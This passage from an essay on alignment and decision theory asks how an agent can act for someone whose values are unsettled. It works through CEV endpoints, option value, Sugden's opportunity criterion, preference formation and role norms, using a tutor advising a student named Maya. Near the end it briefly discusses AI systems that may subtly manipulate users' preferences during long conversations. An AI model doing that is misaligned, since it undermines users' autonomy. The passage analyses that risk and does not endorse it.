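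If an AI finds several endpoints, the result is hard to interpret. The person might really be able to settle into different sets of values, or the AI might have a poor model of her, in which small errors grow until the simulated people no longer resemble her. A single endpoint could also result from a flawed model, if its designers left out the moods and accidents that would have sent her in different directions.

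### When a compromise exists

Suppose the model is good and a woman has two equally likely endpoints. She will value adventure under endpoint A and living near her family under endpoint B. An outside agent is helping her choose between a job overseas (X), a job in her home village (Y) and a job in a city two hours away (Z).

| Option | Score under A | Score under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: overseas | 10 | 0 | 5 |
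| Y: village | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z: city | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The agent can choose Z without knowing which endpoint she will reach, because Z is best on average. Z also avoids the risk of a zero. If the agent had known her endpoint, it could have given her a 10, so she loses 3 points because of the uncertainty.

Now suppose the city is dull and the trains are terrible, so Z scores only 4 under both endpoints, while X and Y each average 5. The agent has to favour one of the people she might become, or wait to see how her values develop. If she chooses now, she loses 5 points on average. The loss from having two endpoints therefore depends on whether there is a good compromise as well as on how far apart they are.

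The endpoints can have different probabilities. If A's is 80%, X averages 8 and beats the original Z. An agent that maximised the average would send her overseas, accepting a 20% chance that she would come to regard the move as worthless. A more cautious agent might still choose the city.

The calculation also puts the scores of two possible selves on one scale, which was a problem for Pettigrew's weighted sum. The answer here is fairly robust, since the original Z keeps the highest average unless a point under one endpoint is worth more than 7/3 (about 2.3) points under the other.

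An agent can sometimes compromise by giving each endpoint part of what it favours. Suppose the woman could spend half her career overseas and half in the village. If her satisfaction is proportional to her time in the right place, she gets 5 under either endpoint, which is no better on average than choosing one. If the first years there add the most, so that satisfaction grows with the square root of the time, she gets 10 × √0.5, or about 7.1. If half a career there achieves little, so that satisfaction grows with the square of the time, she gets only 2.5.

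### Do small differences grow?

Carlsmith worried in a 2024 essay that powerful optimisation could remove such compromises. Two people with similar values may agree about nearly every choice they face in ordinary life. But if each could reshape the world completely, and kept developing their values to match, each might produce a world that the other found almost worthless. He thinks most people may differ from one another in this way. One person's possible endpoints could differ in the same way.

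For example, Alice might come to value either feeling happy or having close friends. In ordinary life an assistant can serve both values by helping her see her friends, because friends usually make people happy. A much more powerful agent might be able to make her happier with a drug, and she could spend the rest of her life contented and alone. That might be an excellent result if she valued happiness, but if she valued friendship, she would have lost what mattered to her.

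Strong optimisation doesn't have to produce this result. Suppose scores under the two endpoints follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. An option that scores three standard deviations above average under one endpoint will typically score 2.7 above under the other, and one that scores ten above will typically score nine. The gap grows, but the option still scores very high under both. Carlsmith's worry applies if the correlation breaks down among extreme options, as it does when the drug separates happiness from friendship.

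A more powerful agent would also have more ways to satisfy both endpoints. It could arrange a life with wonderful friends and plenty of happiness, which might score 9 under each. So greater power makes it more dangerous to optimise for one endpoint and ignore the other, but it may also allow better compromises if the agent looks for them.

Some people expect values to converge to a useful extent, because humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and most grow up among people who teach them how to behave. A participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that extrapolation would point in a fairly consistent direction at first, for instance if a person became twice as intelligent and thought for ten times as long. With much more thinking, it might split between many endpoints. He compared this to a valley that looks smooth from far away but has many hollows in its floor. He suggested stopping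 while the answers still agreed, which would keep much of the benefit of reflection. The two books show that a split can also come early, leaving little agreement to preserve.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that we shouldn't expect most people to both converge on the right moral views and be motivated to act on them. They were more hopeful about compromise, because groups with different values can trade if each cares most about something that matters little to the other. But they warned that threats could destroy much of the value of such bargains, the same weakness Cederborg found in the random dictator.

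Yudkowsky never relied on complete convergence either. In the 2004 essay, he says CEV would find any moral argument that would convince every open-minded person, but he thinks it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of what people should care about exists, so people will have to make some of the decisions themselves.

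## How should an agent act for someone whose values are unsettled?

If people have to decide some of what they value, anyone helping them needs a way to act before they have decided. Maya is 17, plays the cello and gets top marks in chemistry. Some days she wants to be a doctor and other days a professional musician, and she asks her tutor to help her decide. He can't rely on a settled preference, because she may not have one. He also suspects that, whichever she chose, she would be glad of it after a few years.

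The agent would influence Maya's choice of career even by doing nothing. If he acted only when every person she might become would approve, he might say nothing while the application deadlines passed. Five other policies would let him act without first finding out which career she really values.

| Policy | What the tutor does | What he has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep options open | puts off choices that are hard to reverse | what waiting costs and what it would reveal | waiting can cost more than it is worth |
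| Supply opportunities | adds to what Maya can choose and leaves the choice to her | which options exist | she may still be unable to choose, or may want protection from temptation |
| Help preferences form | arranges trials and helps her reflect on them | how her experiences compare with her expectations | the trials also shape what she comes to want |
| Follow a role's norms | does what a good tutor should do | what those norms are | people dispute them, and they may not settle a hard case |
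| Ask, act and ask again | follows her current instructions for a short time | what she wants now and when to ask again | his earlier help affects her later answers |

### Keeping options open

*Option value* is the value of being able to choose later, when you know more. Suppose Maya is choosing between medicine and music, and each is equally likely to be the one that fits the values she settles into. The career that fits will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 4. If she commits now, she can expect (10 + 4)/2 = 7. If she first spends a year studying both and learns which one fits, she gets 10. Being able to wait is therefore worth 3, and she should wait if her total loss from fees, missed earnings and delayed training is less than 3.

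A real trial year is less informative. Let *p* be the chance that the career she now favours would fit her, and *q* the chance that her impression at the end of the year is correct. Committing now is worth 4 + 6p. Waiting and following her new impression is worth 4 + 6q, before costs. So if *q* is greater than *p*,

value of waiting = 6(q − p)

and otherwise waiting is worth nothing.

| Present confidence (*p*) | Reliability of the year (*q*) | Value of waiting | Better choice if the year costs 1 |
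|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | wait |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | wait |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | commit |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | commit |

Committing to one career can also preserve a choice, if she can switch later. Suppose a year of medical school would show her just as reliably which career suits her, and switching to music would then reduce the value of her outcome by 2. She has a 50% chance of needing to switch, so starting medicine now has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 8.5 for a mixed year that reduces the value by 1.5. The loss from switching may also depend on the direction. If a medical school would accept her after a year at a conservatoire, but a conservatoire wouldn't accept a cellist who had barely practised for a year, starting with music would keep more options open.

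Some evidence suggests that students gain by waiting to specialise. Malamud's *Discovering One's Talent* compares graduates in England, where students specialise early, with graduates in Scotland, where they specialise later. The Scottish graduates were less likely to switch to an occupation unrelated to their degree. If degrees mainly provided specific skills, we would expect the Scottish graduates to switch more, because they would have fewer such skills to lose. Malamud concludes that the extra time helps students discover their tastes and talents.

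The benefit may not last, though. Malamud (2007), in *Breadth vs. Depth*, found that people who switched earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and made up the difference within several years. *The major decision* estimates that delaying specialisation is informative but noisy, and that workers who change fields pay a large one-time cost. These studies measure jobs and wages, so by their measures Maya would be well matched if she became a successful surgeon, even if she missed her cello every evening.

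The calculation also assumes that the year would reveal an existing fact about Maya. Suppose instead that she had a 90% chance of coming to approve of whichever career she started. Committing now would then be worth 4 + 6 × 0.9 = 9.4, so waiting could add at most 0.6. The more easily people adapt to what they choose, the weaker the case for waiting. But this uses her later approval to measure how good the choice was, and Maya might not accept that standard today.

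Some AI researchers want to preserve people's options because an AI system may be unable to learn their goals. They call a person's power to reach many different situations *empowerment*. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), two people are in separate locked rooms, and the one with a key has more empowerment even if she never leaves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its objective on the goals people might have, because their actual goals change and may be impossible to identify. The AI still needs to predict how people would behave given each possible goal, and how the world would respond. Yudkowsky advises keeping acceptable paths open when there are several attractors, for a similar reason.

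Helping one person in this way can leave someone else with less power. If the tutor gets Maya the last place on a mixed course, another student loses it. An objective that rewards only keeping options open also gives no credit for choosing one. At 40, Maya could still be qualified for both careers without having pursued either.

### Supplying opportunities

In the calculation above, options matter because they may lead Maya to a better result. The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of preference purification, values options whether or not they do. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by people's opportunities, without assuming that their preferences are coherent. He thinks it is in each person's interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences she has when she chooses, even if they keep changing.

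Suppose Maya sells her cello for £2,000 in September, when she is set on medicine, and buys it back for £2,300 in January. She ends up with the same cello and £300 less, so she might seem to have been better off if nobody had been willing to trade with her. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, Sugden (2007) accepts, awkward as it is, that the opportunity to make a series of individually reasonable choices has positive value even if changing preferences turn the series into a clear loss.

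His defence rests on the *responsible agent*, who thinks of the preferences she will act on later as her own, even if she doesn't know what they will be or wishes they would be different. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes this attitude as leaving future decisions to one's future self. It doesn't commit her to acting on impulse, because she can still deliberate when the time comes, or cultivate new tastes in the meantime. It also avoids having to choose weights for Pettigrew's successive selves, since each self makes her own decisions when her turn comes.

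Sugden was writing about public policy, but a tutor could take the same approach. He would look for more courses, teach Maya both the chemistry and the audition pieces, and let her choose, without needing to know which career she preferred.

In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli (2022) objects that it is often impossible to tell which policy gives someone more opportunity. Sugden says that one set of options offers more opportunity than another only if it contains everything in the other and something extra. The mixed year lets Maya put off her decision, but she can no longer start medicine this autumn. Neither plan includes all the options in the other, so Sugden's criterion can't rank them. Fumagalli also doubts that opportunities have value for people who don't want them. A prospectus for an accountancy course gives Maya another option, but she may spend an evening reading it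 and gain nothing.

Sugden doubts that too much choice paralyses people. In a well-known experiment, shoppers offered 24 jams to taste were less likely to buy one than shoppers offered six. Sugden points out that later research didn't replicate the result, and that shops with enormous ranges do very well. This is a good reply to the worry about having too many options, but Maya has only two careers in mind and still can't choose between them.

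Temptation is a harder problem. Suppose she asks the tutor to lock her cello in a cupboard until her exams are over, then asks for the key two days later. Sugden's formal theory gives no value to being able to restrict one's own future opportunities, so a tutor who followed it would hand over the key, and an assistant that followed it would order Alice's burger. Sugden accepts that some people really do want restrictions, such as to fight an addiction, but thinks these cases are exceptional. Fumagalli replies that people often restrain themselves, and asks why the self who acts should count for more than the self who plans.

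Sugden's strongest defence is that he is asking what the law should enforce. A state might reasonably refuse to hold people to restrictions they set themselves last week, but a friend who had promised to keep the key could reasonably hold on to it until the exams were over.

Another economist, Christian Schubert, proposed judging institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden answered by asking whether you would rather do your weekly shopping in a well-stocked supermarket or in a small shop full of unusual products you have never tried. Most of us would choose the supermarket, which supports his view that learning new preferences is a secondary concern. But people usually know roughly what they want from a supermarket, whereas Maya went to her tutor because she didn't know what she wanted.

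### Helping preferences to form

*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. The paper draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) use the same theory to explain how people develop what they call *agentic preferences*, which are stable, reasonable and autonomous enough to justify a nudge.

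In their account, a person tries out an identity by making a choice. She gets feedback from her own feelings and from other people, thinks about it, adjusts her preferences and chooses again. Their example is a would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course. If skipping the gym makes her miserable, she may have the right ambition but need a different way to get fit, such as swimming. If she doesn't mind, she might prefer a research job on the ground. The tutor could similarly ask how Maya feels after a month without practising.

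Fabian and Dold list seven signs of an agentic preference. The person has learned it from experience, and it serves a larger goal and fits her identity. Satisfying it feels about as good as she expected. She chooses the same way repeatedly, without much thought and without having to force herself. A policymaker doesn't need to find all seven, but Maya's career preferences would show very few. Fabian and Dold use school-leavers choosing a degree as an example of people who probably don't have agentic preferences yet. They also think that when someone's agentic preferences conflict, nudgers should normally let her resolve the conflict herself.

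The tutor can stand back and still help. He could arrange for Maya to spend weekends in a hospital and with an orchestra, ask her beforehand what she expects to enjoy, and compare her answers with what she reports afterwards. He needs her to report honestly, but he doesn't have to know which career is right.

But he will also influence the result, because he picks the ward, the orchestra and the questions. Fabian and Dold note that people's opinions of themselves depend especially on the approval of those they value. The learning process can also reinforce itself, because good feedback leads people to invest more in whatever produced it.

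Pólya's urn, a simple model, shows how much this could matter. A bag holds one red ball for medicine and one blue ball for music. Each weekend Maya draws a ball at random, spends the weekend on that activity, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. The extra ball represents the effect of practice, which makes her better at the activity and keener to do it again. In the long run, the share of weekends she spends on music settles at a steady figure. Before she starts, every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the tutor chooses music for the first weekend, the chance that she spends most of her weekends on it in the long run rises from 50% to 75%.

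He could reduce this influence by giving her ten weekends of each before letting her draw. Choosing the next weekend for her would then raise the chance for music only from 50% to 58%. But giving her equal amounts of both would also make her more likely to go on dividing her time. The bag would now contain 11 balls of each colour, and the chance that her long-run share of music stayed between 40% and 60% would be about two in three, compared with one in five at the start.

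The model leaves out any real difference in how well the two lives suit Maya. If she fainted at the sight of blood, bad weekends would presumably push her away from medicine however many red balls she had. Still, the model shows that a preference could become stable, habitual and satisfying because of an accident in the first month. The tutor can't avoid influencing her, but he can tell her about his influence and let her choose the trials and change course.

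### Following the norms of a role

Doctors, teachers and trustees often act for people who haven't made up their minds. A doctor explains the treatments and asks for consent. A music teacher may insist on scales that a pupil finds boring, and a trustee may refuse to release money before the agreed date. The norms of these roles guide them without requiring a complete account of what the other person values.

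*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms appropriate to their role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on, instead of trying only to satisfy preferences. An assistant can reasonably serve preferences that have changed because the person has learned something. But when her values themselves change, her preferences don't show whether to serve her old values or her new ones, so the assistant needs a standard other than her preferences.

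They think AI developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard of good conduct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some options may be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If medicine and music were exactly equal for Maya, a £500 bursary for medicine would settle the matter. If the bursary leaves her just as torn, the two careers probably weren't equal. By their standard, a good assistant helps someone with incomparable options make an informed choice, without claiming to know which is best. The tutor should therefore tell Maya about night shifts and freelance incomes, and correct her if she thinks doctors never play in orchestras. He shouldn't invent a score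 that ranks one career above the other.

He could also use the norms to decide when to apply the other policies, such as delaying before she pays a large deposit or suggesting a trial when she has no experience. But norms bring back some of the earlier difficulties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to let people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, which requires an account of which changes are acceptable. People also disagree about norms. A music teacher may think a good tutor encourages rare talent, while a careers adviser may think he should discuss how she would pay her rent. Negotiation could produce a rule that everyone involved accepts, but others with an interest in her choice, such as a health service short of doctors, might also want a say.

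A written norm may also be too vague to follow. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has been told to be helpful. When a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which represent the reasons behind values and how the values fit together. One method asks people what they pay attention to when they make a choice, and which values would make someone wiser in that situation. The paper reports that in a study of this method, 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging for negotiating norms, though people can still reach a bad answer through a process they agree is fair.

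*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) asks whether the norms for a human role should apply to an AI system in the same role. An AI tutor can be available at any hour, which is useful but may encourage unhealthy dependence. Human tutors work limited hours, so their profession may never have needed a rule about constant availability.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that standards appropriate to a role may sometimes override preferences. This seems right if Maya wants the tutor to write her application essay, but it would be dangerous if he decided that a good tutor steers gifted chemistry students into medicine.

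*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the legal idea of a *fiduciary*, someone with special duties because another person depends on them, to AI developers. It argues that developers owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour to users who come to rely on their AI assistants. Loyalty would presumably stop a tutoring company from steering Maya towards a medical school that paid it commission, whatever she turned out to value. But an honest and careful tutor would still have to decide whether to suggest the hospital or the orchestra first.

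### Asking again

Maya could give the tutor instructions that last only a month. She might ask him to book a hospital weekend and an audition, then check with her before doing anything else. He would need to know what she wants this month, not what she will want next year. This works best for steps she can undo. She can easily cancel an audition, but if she turns down a place at medical school she may not be able to get it back, so he should ask her again just before she does.

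Fabian and Dold prefer consent given before a nudge to approval given afterwards. The two are hard to separate when an agent keeps returning for instructions, because his earlier help affects the person's later consent. Maya's consent in March comes before that month's help but after February's. If in February the agent introduced her to an inspiring surgeon and took her to a dull rehearsal, her request in March for more hospital visits is partly approval of what he has already done.

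Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI systems. After a long conversation, it can be hard to tell which preferences users would have stated for themselves and which were suggestions they simply accepted. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to test reliably whether an AI system is helping someone think through a question of value or subtly manipulating them.

As a precaution, the tutor can ask what she wants before making suggestions, or have someone else ask. He can also wait before asking, since some of his influence may fade. But a long wait has the same drawbacks as any other delay, and a deadline may pass in the meantime.

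He could also keep a record of her earlier answers. If Maya wrote in September that she would hate to give up playing, and she hasn't touched the cello since January, he should remind her of this before she withdraws from the audition, so that she can notice the change and ask how it happened. Her earlier answer shouldn't override her current decision, because she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

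None of these precautions can undo a lasting influence. If the surgeon changed what Maya values, she may give the same answer six months later to anyone who asks. The tutor will then know what she wants, but not what she would have wanted if he had taken her to a better rehearsal.
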